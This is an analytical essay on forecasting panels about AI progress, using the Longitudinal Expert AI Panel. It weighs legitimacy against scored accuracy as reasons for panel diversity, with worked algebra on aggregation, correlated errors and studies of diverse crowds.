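# Legitimacy and accuracy as reasons for diverse AI forecasting panels

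## What a forecasting panel does and the two reasons for making it diverse

A forecasting panel is a chosen group of people who each give forecasts on the same questions. The organisers may publish those forecasts individually, by subgroup, or as an aggregate, which is usually the mean or median of all the members' forecasts. Governments, companies and charities turn to panels when they must plan for something with little precedent, such as the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

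Organisers of AI panels often hear that they should recruit from more disciplines, more countries and more than one side of politics, or recruit people who think in different ways. The usual reasons are that policymakers and the public will trust a mixed panel more readily and that a mixed panel will forecast better. People easily conflate the two, since "diversity is good for the panel" covers both, and an organiser can believe both for years without finding out where they differ.

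The design of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) reflects both reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast and how well, launched the panel in June 2025, and its *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and the results of the first three monthly rounds, or waves. By then 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public. It reports the three groups separately, so the public's answers don't affect the experts' median. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting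 Panel* lists a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the expert panel. The panel is still running, and the Institute held its eighth wave in April and May 2026. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both that wave and the first (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

### From many forecasts to one score

LEAP's members answer five or six questions a month. For some they give the probability of an event, and for others they estimate a quantity, such as the share of US work hours in 2030 in which workers will have help from generative AI. When estimating a quantity, a member typically gives a middle estimate, a low figure with a 25% chance that the truth is below it, and a high figure with a 25% chance that the truth is above it. The Institute then takes the median of the experts' middle estimates, which for work hours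 was 18%. One wild answer barely moves a median. When members divide 100% among several scenarios, the Institute uses the mean instead, because separate medians might not add up to 100%.

Murphy and colleagues justify combining the answers with a finding from many fields that an aggregate is usually more accurate than a large majority of the individual forecasts in it. They note that this result, as researchers usually state it, assumes independent and unbiased judgments, and that LEAP makes its members' judgments less independent by showing them all the same background data.

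Once the outcome is known, anyone can measure how close a forecast came. Scored accuracy means closeness to known outcomes under a rule fixed in advance, and for probabilities the common rule is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take LEAP's question whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In 2025 the median expert put the chance at 60%. On a yes, that forecast scores

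(1 − 0.6)² = 0.16,

and on a no it scores (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. A member at exactly 81% scores about 0.04 on a yes and 0.66 on a no; a member at 30% scores 0.49 and 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 each time, which makes a handy mark for having added nothing.

Under this rule members do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Suppose a member privately thinks an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. They date back at least to the 1950s, when meteorologists wanted a way to both encourage truthful forecasts and compare forecasters (Witkowski et al., 2021). For quantities, LEAP uses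 a relative of the Brier score called the S-score, which penalises misses unevenly. The true value should fall below a member's low figure only a quarter of the time, so a low figure that turns out too high is penalised three times as heavily per unit as one that turns out too low. With this weighting, members do best on average by reporting the 25th percentile they actually believe.

LEAP pays each expert a flat fee of $166.67 a survey, each superforecaster $83.33 and each member of the public $8. The Institute adds prizes for accuracy, based on these scores, and for well-argued explanations. The accuracy prizes have some experimental support. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, found that forecasters working under a proper scoring rule were more accurate than a control group. But Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the prize money goes to the few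 best scores, a member may gain by taking a risk and giving more extreme forecasts than she believes. How far this affects LEAP depends on the prize formula, which the Institute had not fully published in 2025.

A long enough record of scores also shows which people forecast well. LEAP's superforecasters qualified by their results in one of two ways, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Neither route requires a degree, a job title or knowledge of AI.

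### Kinds of diversity

A panel can be diverse in several ways, and evidence about one kind of diversity does not necessarily apply to the others. Social diversity means differences in group membership, such as sex, nationality, class and politics. Political diversity merits separate attention because a person's politics may come with beliefs about regulation, companies or economic growth that bear directly on a forecast. Professional diversity means differences in discipline and employer. Cognitive diversity means differences in the information, models and methods that members use to forecast.

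Two economists of the same age and nationality in the same department might forecast the use of AI at work differently. One looks at how quickly firms took up earlier technologies, and the other adds up the tasks that workers already hand to chatbots. They are nearly identical socially and professionally but far apart cognitively. A Brazilian policy analyst and a Canadian engineer have different backgrounds, but if both extend the same trend line, having both on the panel adds little to the forecast.

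Before sending invitations, an organiser can look up people's employers and nationalities but not how they reason, so organisers tend to use visible diversity as a proxy for cognitive diversity. Whether it is a good proxy is an open question. The results of LEAP's first waves are a reason for caution, because its four professional groups gave much the same forecasts.

### Whom LEAP invites and how it weights them

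LEAP's expert sampling frame, the list of people who could be invited to the survey, has four parts. For computer science, the Institute listed highly cited AI authors, balanced by age, and authors of top-rated papers at two leading conferences. For economics, it listed highly cited writers on technology and AI, along with the members of a standing panel of prominent US economists. For industry, it listed contributors to the most advanced models and technical staff at AI companies that have raised at least $500 million. For policy, it picked up to five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes. It also added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

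It also asked invitees to recommend two people they expected largely to agree with and two they expected largely to disagree with. This request added 172 invitees and targeted difference of opinion directly, while the rest of the frame was based on profession and prominence.

The initial sampling frame listed 1,773 people and the expanded one 4,013, so most of those listed never took part. People who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it, and in LEAP's case they did. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with how best to direct resources towards improving the world, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

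The Institute corrects for this with a technique called raking. It adjusts the weight of each respondent's answers for one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the weighted panel roughly matches the initial frame on all of them. If the Institute weighted only for ties to Effective Altruism, each affiliated respondent would have a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, and everyone else would have a weight of 86/72, or about 1.2. In practice, it also rakes on experience, age, gender, continent, education and laboratory affiliation. After weighting, 12% of the first-wave panel had ties to Effective Altruism and 16% worked at a top laboratory. Weighting hardly changed the published forecasts. In each of the three waves, the typical difference between weighted and unweighted expert medians was zero, and the largest was 0.38 of a standard deviation.

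The Institute gives each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight, so the 68 economists together count for as much as the 119 policy specialists. Unlike the other weights, this one reflects a judgement that each profession deserves an equal say. It does not correct for non-response, because the four groups were not equal in the sampling frame either. It also cannot be a reward for accuracy, because the Institute fixed the shares before it had scored any of the groups.

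Raking can only make a panel match the make-up of its frame. The Institute's targets for LEAP's experts are 60% living in North America, 23% in Europe, 14% in Asia and 3% anywhere else, with men making up 78% of the total. The Institute doesn't weight the experts by political party, but it does weight the public sample to match the US population by party, age, gender, ethnicity, income and education. For that sample, it also sent extra invitations to Republicans over 50 and to people without a college degree. Murphy and colleagues call the expert panel "representative" in a deliberately narrow sense, meaning that it represents the experts in the frame and not people elsewhere who will live with AI's effects.

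### Two aims in one panel

LEAP builds its frame by seeking experts whom policymakers and other decision-makers "would be most inclined to consult" about AI. This rule selects people for their standing with that audience. It could also select indirectly for accuracy, since policymakers may consult people who know the field. But a citation count doesn't measure how well someone forecasts, and the Institute recruited the superforecasters separately to include people with a forecasting record. The frame also depends on a guess about whom policymakers consult. Murphy and colleagues say they believe that it closely tracks the groups policymakers turn to.

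The fees are further evidence of this. The flat fee for experts is twice that for superforecasters, but the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90, so experts earn roughly four times as much per minute. Presumably the panel has to pay this much to get busy, well-known people to answer.

The accuracy prizes and the Institute's plans serve a different aim. As questions resolve, the Institute intends to identify the most accurate individuals among the experts, superforecasters and public, compare the four professions, and show members their own results. Murphy and colleagues expect policymakers may want to rely on the best performers. They have already tried a similar selection on the public sample, dividing 832 people into a more accurate half and a less accurate half by their scores on earlier, unrelated questions. The two groups' answers were statistically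 indistinguishable on half of the AI forecasts.

For now, LEAP's standing comes mostly from who is on it. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched a separate project in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), it cited LEAP's ninth wave, in which "experts" put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by mid-century. No one can score either forecast yet, so readers who give them weight do so because experts made them.

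### The two rationales as claims

The accuracy rationale supports a kind of diversity only if organisers can expect it to improve the panel's scored accuracy. To justify recruiting for nationality on this ground, for example, they must also claim that a panel with members from more countries will earn a lower Brier score than a panel of the same size chosen some other way. But the more international panel might do no better on the same questions, or might do worse. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), drawing on a large forecasting competition that ran for several years, found that small crowds of elite forecasters outperformed larger, less select ones. It compared crowds by size and skill, not diversity, but it does show that admitting more people can reduce accuracy.

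The legitimacy rationale is that a panel should be diverse because the people who must use its forecasts, or live with decisions based on them, will or should then accept it. That they will accept it is a prediction, and it is false if policymakers or citizens trust identical forecasts equally whether they come from a mixed panel or a uniform one, or if they care about something else entirely, such as who paid for the work. Whether they should accept it is a moral and political question that no survey can settle. The rationale could still be wrong on this point, for example because perhaps nobody is owed a seat on a body whose only job is to estimate what will happen.

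Both rationales favour a candidate for an open seat who would make the aggregate more accurate and the panel more acceptable, such as an economist whom ministers already know and who has good data that no current member has seen. Both count against a candidate who would do neither. In these two cases, organisers need not decide which rationale they hold.

They do have to choose between accuracy and legitimacy when a candidate helps with only one. An unknown hobbyist with a superb forecasting record and methods unlike everyone else's may improve the aggregate without adding to the panel's legitimacy, and may even reduce it if critics ask what qualifies a stranger to forecast AI. A respected figure from a country or political camp that the panel lacks may make many more people willing to listen, while her forecasts repeat those of other members or make the aggregate less accurate. The dispute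 over diverse panels is about candidates like these. Including the respected figure widens the panel's audience, but the panel pays her fee and either gives up a seat that might have gone to a better forecaster, if her forecasts only repeat the others', or produces a less accurate forecast, if hers make the aggregate worse.

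## When a new member makes the panel's forecast more accurate

Whether a candidate would make a panel's aggregate more accurate depends on how large her errors are and on how closely they resemble the errors the panel already makes. For a panel that reports the mean of its members' forecasts, simple algebra settles how the two combine. Advocates of diverse panels usually quote only one piece of that algebra, the diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page made popular:

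squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts

"Diversity" in the theorem's name means only the variance, which is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and their mean. It leaves out the uncertainty each member states about her own forecast, which a pooled distribution would include.

The proof splits each member's error into two parts, the difference between her forecast and the panel's mean and the difference between that mean and the truth. Squaring their sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The products cancel across the whole panel because the forecasts' total distance above their mean equals their total distance below it. So the average squared error equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean, which is the theorem rearranged. According to *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011), Krogh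 and Vedelsby proved a version of the theorem in 1995 for groups of neural networks that pool their predictions.

Suppose three members forecast 12%, 18% and 30% for LEAP's question about the share of AI-assisted work hours in 2030, and the true share turns out to be 24%. Their errors are −12, −6 and +6 percentage points, so the average squared error is (144 + 36 + 36)/3 = 72. Their mean forecast is 20%, and the variance of the forecasts is (64 + 4 + 100)/3 = 56. The theorem gives 72 − 56 = 16 for the squared error of the mean, which is correct because 20% misses by 4 points.

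A variance is never negative, so by squared error the mean always does at least as well as the members do on average. It is tempting to go further and read the formula as a recipe, in which more variance means less error. But a new member changes both terms at once. Here is the same panel with each of two possible newcomers:

| Panel | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
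|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | 20% | 72 | 56 | 16 |
| With a fourth at 8% | 17% | 118 | 69 | 49 |
| With a fourth at 40% | 25% | 118 | 117 | 1 |

Both newcomers miss by 16 points, more than anyone already on the panel, and both raise the variance. Yet adding one triples the panel's squared error, while adding the other nearly eliminates it. The theorem holds in every row, so it cannot be a reason to invite either of them.

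*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a two-person case in which the variance more than triples while the squared error of the mean grows more than fortyfold. A crowd can go badly wrong however much its members disagree, provided their average error is larger still. Romaniega points out that Page made a mistake about this in a lecture, inferring from the formula that a crowd goes badly wrong only when its members think alike. Page is more careful in *The Diversity Bonus*, warning that picking the three most diverse people "makes even less sense" than picking the three most accurate.

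In practice, when forecasts vary widely, their mean tends to have a large error. Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, used 3,053 sets of economists' forecasts to test a model that predicts this pattern, and found strong support for it. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found the same pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly survey of US economists. But both studies compare different questions, so they do not show how a more varied panel would have done on the same question. A sudden recession, for example, would presumably make forecasts vary more and also make their mean less accurate.

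### The test for one newcomer

A more useful calculation starts with the panel as it stands. Let it have n members, and let its mean miss the truth by e, where a positive e means the mean is too high. A newcomer's forecast misses by d. The new mean then misses by

(n·e + d) / (n + 1).

If e is positive, the new mean is closer to the truth exactly when this quantity lies between −e and e. Multiplying through by n + 1 and subtracting n·e gives the condition

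−(2n + 1)·e < d < e.

If the panel's mean was too low, the signs reverse.

For a panel of ten, a newcomer makes the mean more accurate if her error d lies between −21e and e, where e is the panel's error. If the panel's mean is 52% and the truth is 50%, e is 2 points, and any newcomer who forecasts between 8% and 52% brings the mean closer to the truth. Someone who forecasts exactly 50% brings it only to 51.8%, because she is one of eleven forecasters. Someone who forecasts 30% brings it to exactly 50%, although her own error is ten times the panel's.

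The condition is lopsided because of bracketing. Two forecasts, or the average forecasts of two groups, bracket the truth when one is too high and the other too low. If the truth is 24%, forecasts of 18% and 30% bracket it and average to exactly 24%. Forecasts of 12% and 18% are both too low, and their mean misses by 9 points, the same as the two members' average miss. A newcomer who errs in the same direction as the panel's mean has to be more accurate than that mean to improve it, but one who errs in the opposite direction can be many times less accurate and still help.

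No organiser knows e or d in advance, so the test that matters is whether the newcomer helps on average over the questions the panel will face. Write E[...] for that average. The new mean has a lower expected squared error when E[(n·e + d)²] is less than (n + 1)²·E[e²]. Expanding the squares and collecting terms gives

E[d²] + 2n·E[ed] < (2n + 1)·E[e²].

E[d²] measures the newcomer's inaccuracy, and E[e²] the panel's. E[ed] is positive when the newcomer and the panel tend to be wrong in the same direction, and negative when they tend to be wrong in opposite directions. A negative value lowers the left-hand side, so even an inaccurate newcomer can satisfy the inequality. *When Networks Disagree* (Perrone and Cooper, 1992) derives an equivalent rule for deciding whether to add another neural network to an average.

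For a panel of ten, the condition becomes E[d²] + 20·E[ed] < 21·E[e²]. Suppose the panel typically misses by 10 points, where "typically" means the square root of the average squared error. The right-hand side is then 2,100. How inaccurate a newcomer can be and still help depends on the correlation between her errors and the panel's, calculated here as E[ed] divided by the product of the two typical errors:

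| Correlation with the panel's errors | Newcomer helps if her typical error is below |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 70 points |
| 0 | 46 points |
| 0.5 | 18 points |
| 0.9 | 11 points |
| 1 | 10 points |

In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion in a more general framework. They found that a less skilled judge can improve a crowd if she differs enough from its other members, and that negatively correlated errors are better than independent ones.

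On a yes-or-no question, the outcome lies at one end of the probability scale, so no two forecasts can fall on opposite sides of it. A newcomer therefore improves the panel's forecast on a single question only if its own forecast is closer to the outcome than the panel's. Over many questions, errors can still cancel if the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the event's true frequency. Suppose a panel of ten has a mean forecast of 60% for events that happen half the time, and a newcomer's forecast of 30% lowers the mean to 57%. The panel's Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.18 when the event happens and improves from 0.36 to 0.33 when it does not, so on average it improves from 0.260 to 0.255.

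### How many independent forecasts a panel contains

Members of a panel usually err together. In *Combining Forecasts*, a research review, Armstrong (2001) noted that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, "and often highly so". One cause is that experts draw on the same information, as Clemen and Winkler (1986) pointed out. LEAP's shared background data adds to this.

To see what this costs, suppose that every member's errors average zero and have the same expected square, σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The squared error of the mean contains n squares, each worth σ² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different members' errors, each worth ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives an expected squared error of

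σ²·(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore as accurate as a smaller panel of independent members, whose size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 1.56 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.66. This effective number of independent forecasts never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit here is 1.67 no matter how many members join. The same limit applies to people and AI models. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent information sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones.

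A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) used forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2023 to measure the accuracy of the average forecast in groups of one to twenty economists, drawn repeatedly at random. As the groups grew, the squared error levelled off at about 60% of a single economist's for inflation and about 80% for economic growth, with most of the reduction achieved by groups of five to ten. In the formula above, the share of the error that remains in a very large panel is ρ, so these figures imply correlations of roughly 0.6 and 0.8. At those correlations, averaging the survey's roughly 40 participants is about as accurate as averaging 1.6 independent forecasters for inflation and 1.2 for growth.

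This holds even if the economists are not interchangeable. Diebold and colleagues prove that the accuracy of randomly chosen groups depends only on the average size and average correlation of the errors, but a particular outsider may be far from average on both. Their result shows that more people of the same kind add little. If the ten members' errors have a correlation of 0.6 and an eleventh member resembles them in every respect, adding that member reduces the expected squared error from 0.640σ² to 0.636σ².

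Lowering the correlation between members' errors improves the forecast much more than adding members does. If ten members have a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.6, they are equivalent to 2.7 independent forecasters, more than a panel with a correlation of 0.6 could reach by adding any number of members. The panel's forecast would still be more accurate even if its members' individual squared errors were up to 73% larger. This is the strongest mathematical case for cognitive diversity on a panel, and it depends on the new members' errors really being less correlated. Armstrong advises combining forecasts that use different data or methods. One study in the review, of company earnings forecasts, found that averaging two sets of analysts' judgments cut the error by 0.6% relative to the average error of the forecasts combined, while averaging a judgment with a statistical extrapolation cut it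 by 5.2%.

Averaging leaves the members' average bias in place, along with the error from their correlation. In a formula that Page uses in teaching, the expected squared error of the mean includes the square of that bias. If everyone tends to underestimate AI by 5 points, this adds 25 to the expected squared error, however large the panel is. New members reduce this part of the error only if their bias is smaller or in the opposite direction.

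### When the panel reports a median

LEAP reports the median expert forecast for most quantities, and the algebra above does not apply to medians. The diversity prediction theorem requires distances above and below the mean to cancel out, and distances from a median don't always cancel.

Suppose a panel has ten members and its two middle forecasts are 17% and 19%, so the median is 18%. A newcomer who says 22% raises the median to 19%, and so does one who says 90%. If the panel instead reported its mean, and that was 20%, the newcomer who says 90% would raise it to 26%. The effect on the median depends on which side of the middle the newcomer is on. She makes the median more accurate if the truth is on her side, unless the two middle forecasts are so far apart that the median moves past the truth and ends up further from it.

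A median therefore limits both the harm from a wild forecast and the benefit from a useful outlier. On a panel of hundreds, one newcomer will rarely move the median much, so an organiser who wants to correct a shared error has to recruit many forecasters who don't share it. It isn't clear that panels lose accuracy by reporting medians. Armstrong's review includes a study of 22 experts that found little difference between means and medians, and another of 16 economists in which the median's average error was about 4.8% smaller than the mean's.

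### Does diversity trump ability?

Hong and Page (2004) made the bolder claim that "diversity trumps ability" in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. People still cite the phrase to support diverse groups of all kinds, but the paper is about searching for solutions.

In Hong and Page's simulation, 2,000 points lie in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A "problem solver" is a simple computer routine with three jump lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries its jumps in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three jumps finds one. In a group, when one solver gets stuck, the next continues from that point, until none can improve on it. With jumps of up to 12, a group of the ten best individual solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while a group of ten solvers chosen at random reached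 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar jumps, so they added less to one another's search. However, individual ability hardly varied. In one typical run, the best solver averaged 87.3 and the worst 84.3.

Hong and Page also proved that, under four assumptions, solvers drawn at random will for some group sizes outperform an equal number of top performers picked from a larger draw. The assumptions are that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best one, that whenever a solver gets stuck short of the best solution another can improve on its position, and that one solver is better on average than all the others.

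The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial. If there are six solvers, with unlimited copies of each, fifty drawn at random will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the best point. But the best fifty of 10,000 random draws will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, which sometimes gets stuck. On her account, the theorem shows only that six different solvers together outperform one of them alone. She also found a counterexample in which two points have the same value. She reproduced the simulation's result but credited randomness instead of diversity, because groups she assembled to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

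Daniel Kuehn defended the theorem in 2017, replying that a simple rule for breaking ties repairs it. Romaniega rejects this because a tie-break only chooses between two equally good points and does not get the group to the better point beyond them. Daniel Singer defended the role of diversity in 2019, arguing that Thompson's result depends on how one measures diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. Romaniega reversed the result with modest changes. The able group wins if one member of the diverse group can make a single solution worse and the search ends when two members undo each other's moves. Thompson's criticism of the theorem looks sound insofar as the theorem's assumptions already contain nearly all of its conclusion.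 The simulation remains an example of diversity helping where individual abilities are almost equal.

Even a flawless theorem about search would not apply directly to averaging. Hong and Page give the example of designing a petrol engine, where engineers can test each design and keep the best, so a bad suggestion wastes only time. Members of a forecasting panel can't check a forecast of work hours in 2030 when they make it. Every forecast goes into the mean, so a member who is badly wrong in the panel's usual direction makes the result worse, which violates Hong and Page's assumption that no one ever makes a solution worse. Search can also lead a group to a solution that none of its members would have found alone, whereas a mean always lies within the range of the members' forecasts. A panel comes closer to searching when its members read one another's reasons and can check the facts others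 have found.

Forecasting panels may still gain more from diversity than search teams do, for a different reason. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) summarises earlier research and reports that diversity matters more than individual ability when groups estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical problems. Estimates improve when errors cancel, so the benefit again depends on E[ed].

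### What the accuracy rationale requires of a candidate

Suppose the panel of ten that typically misses by 10 points has one open seat. A prominent economist typically misses by 12 points, and her errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the panel's. A hobbyist typically misses by 20 points, with a correlation of 0.3. For the economist, E[d²] + 20·E[ed] is 144 + 2,160 = 2,304, which is over the limit of 2,100. For the hobbyist, it is 400 + 1,200 = 1,600, which is under the limit. Adding the economist would raise the panel's expected squared error from 100 to 101.7, while adding the hobbyist would lower it to 95.9.

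Under the accuracy rationale, a candidate must have a total below that limit, and if several do, the one with the lowest total is preferred. Her nationality, politics or discipline matters only as evidence about the two terms. Because the formula multiplies E[ed] by 2n, resemblance to the panel matters more relative to individual skill as the panel grows, although each newcomer also moves the mean less.

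The organiser has to estimate these terms before outcomes are known, because that is when she fills the seat and when people use the forecasts. Once a candidate submits forecasts, the organiser can see how far they are from the panel's mean, but not whether they are in the direction of the truth. After a question resolves, she can easily tell who would have improved the panel's answer, but a single result may depend heavily on luck. She can estimate the terms better from a set of earlier questions that both the candidate and the panel answered.

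Such estimates are rough. With twenty resolved questions in common, an estimated correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.17. For the panel of ten, correlations within one standard error of that estimate put the largest acceptable typical error between about 14 and 24 points. Past results may also be a poor guide. Allen and Webber (2025), in *Consensus, diversity, and the wisdom of the crowd*, collected predictions of the final English Premier League table for two consecutive seasons and found that the scores from the diversity prediction theorem changed from one season to the next. Without a shared record, an organiser must rely on visible proxies such as profession or country, and only experiments can show how well those predict E[ed].

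## What studies of diverse groups found about accuracy

Recruiting for nationality, sex or politics makes a panel more accurate only if people from different social groups make different errors. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (De Oliveira and Nisbett, 2018) tested this with simulations and seven survey studies, comparing crowds of eight people from one social group with equally large crowds from several. It found that a small mixed crowd can outperform a uniform one only if social identity predicts people's judgments, its effect is at least moderate, and the groups' average estimates fall on both sides of the true value. The survey questions rarely met all three conditions, and where mixed crowds did better, the margin was usually very small.

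An example shows how the conditions work. Suppose two groups estimate a percentage, and the answers within each group scatter around that group's average with a standard deviation of 10 points. If we average the answers of eight independent people, from either group or both, this scatter adds 100/8 = 12.5 to the expected squared error. The average of eight people from one group also has that group's full bias, while the average of four people from each has the mean of the two biases. The table shows the typical errors in points.

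| Where the two groups' averages lie | Eight from one group | Four from each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point either side of the truth | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 points either side | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 points either side | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 and 10 points too low | 6.1 or 10.6 | 8.3 |

In the top row, the groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect in psychology, and mixing them hardly matters. When they differ by 0.5, a moderate effect, mixing cuts the typical error by 18%. The bottom row has the same moderate gap, but both groups' estimates are too low. An organiser who picked one group at random would expect a typical error of about 8.4, so mixing barely helps. An organiser who knew which group was better would do best to recruit only from that group.

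Even with bracketing, the mixed crowd may not beat the better group. When each group's average is treated as a single forecast, the newcomer condition also requires the worse group's bias to be less than three times the better group's.

University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) lists gender, race, religion, background and even interests as forms of social diversity in De Oliveira and Nisbett's research. It also separates the two rationales, saying that diverse boards and juries can help ensure fair representation but reporting little benefit for predictions. The paper is mainly about a layperson consulting whoever is at hand, and a panel of specialists might behave differently. But an organiser who expects a large gain in accuracy from social diversity now needs a reason to think her questions are unusual.

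### Mixing ways of thinking

Cognitive diversity has done better in experiments. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) told some participants to answer by intuition, within seconds, and others to think carefully about their reasons, with no time limit. A control group had unlimited time and no instructions. They then drew thousands of random crowds from the answers and compared crowds of a single type with crowds that were half intuitive and half analytical.

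In their first study, 152 people estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Crowds of ten analytical judges missed by 101 years on average and crowds of ten intuitive judges by 99, while mixed crowds of ten missed by 77. The gap was wider with crowds of 48, which missed by 88 years if analytical, 82 if intuitive and 52 if mixed. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.18 when both were analytical, 0.07 when both were intuitive and −0.03 when there was one of each.

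The third study is the most relevant to recruitment because its intuitive judges were clearly worse than its analytical ones. Nearly 3,700 people each estimated one person's weight from a photograph. The average analytical judge missed by 32 pounds and the average intuitive judge by 39. In crowds of 30, analytical judges missed by 27 pounds, intuitive judges by 33 and mixed crowds by 20. If both types had always erred in the same direction, a mixed crowd would have missed by about 30 pounds, midway between them. So the two types must have erred in opposite directions on many photographs. This meets the third of de Oliveira and Nisbett's conditions through a difference in method instead of identity.

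Only the second study involved forecasts. Ninety-eight people gave probabilities for a win, a draw or a loss in each of the 48 group matches of the 2018 football World Cup. Errors, measured against the probabilities implied by betting odds, correlated at about 0.8 between judges of the same type and 0.41 between judges of different types. Keck and Tang used a Brier score that adds up the squared differences between forecast and result for all three outcomes, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2. Mixed crowds of ten scored 0.70, while intuitive and analytical crowds both scored 0.75. Giving every outcome a one-third chance would score 0.67, so the mixed crowds' forecasts were still less accurate than ones that required no knowledge of football.

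Keck and Tang suggest that their results differ from de Oliveira and Nisbett's because people who differ demographically often don't think differently. They also warn that intuitive answers would probably make a crowd less accurate on problems that need formal logic, and they could not observe how their participants reasoned. The experiment's design may matter more to a forecasting panel than its size, because participants were assigned to their methods at random, so the gain came without recruiting anyone different. An organiser could try something similar with her existing members by asking half of them to extend past trends and the other half to list what might stop a technology from spreading. This approach is untested with experts on questions about AI.

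Similarities that recruitment forms don't record can also affect a group's accuracy. *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser* reports two studies, with 602 participants in total, in which twins made numerical judgments. It found that pairs of unrelated people were more accurate than pairs of twins. Twins usually share an upbringing as well as genes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it fits the general rule that similar people tend to make the same mistakes.

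### Groups whose members interact

Social diversity has a better record in some experiments where people respond to one another. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes one in which Levine and colleagues had people in South East Asia and North America trade in an artificial property market. Everyone received all the information needed to value the properties. Participants first sat together briefly, so they could see who they would trade with, and then communicated only by buying and selling. In both regions, ethnically diverse groups priced the properties more accurately than homogeneous groups and were less prone to bubbles.

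These traders could learn from each other's prices and revise their own. Panel members can't do this if they answer separately and the organiser takes the median, so the result is more relevant to panels that show members one another's forecasts. The correct prices could also be worked out from information the traders already had, which made their task much easier than forecasting AI in 2040.

The best-known evidence on political diversity comes from teams of Wikipedia editors. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) found that politically balanced teams produced better articles than one-sided ones. An article improves when an opponent spots a missing source or an unfair sentence, and editors can keep the correction and discard the rest. This process is closer to Hong and Page's search for solutions than to averaging forecasts, so the study doesn't show whether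 a politically mixed panel would earn a better Brier score.

### Do groups of AI forecasters differ enough?

LEAP lets us apply de Oliveira and Nisbett's conditions to AI. Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's four professions on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (six pairs of professions on each forecast) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

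Murphy and colleagues caution that comparisons between subgroups have less statistical power and can miss real differences. They would have missed many small ones. But with roughly 70 to 120 people in each profession, a test of this kind should detect a moderate difference of half a standard deviation about 80% of the time. If moderate differences had been the norm, more than 300 of the comparisons would have been significant. So a person's profession barely predicts their forecast, and the effect is almost certainly too small to satisfy the second condition.

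On questions that let members state a range, disagreement between the experts accounts for 51% of the total variation in LEAP's pooled distributions, and each member's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Almost none of that disagreement is between professions. An organiser who wants a wider range of views can find it among economists alone, and adding a fifth profession might not widen it.

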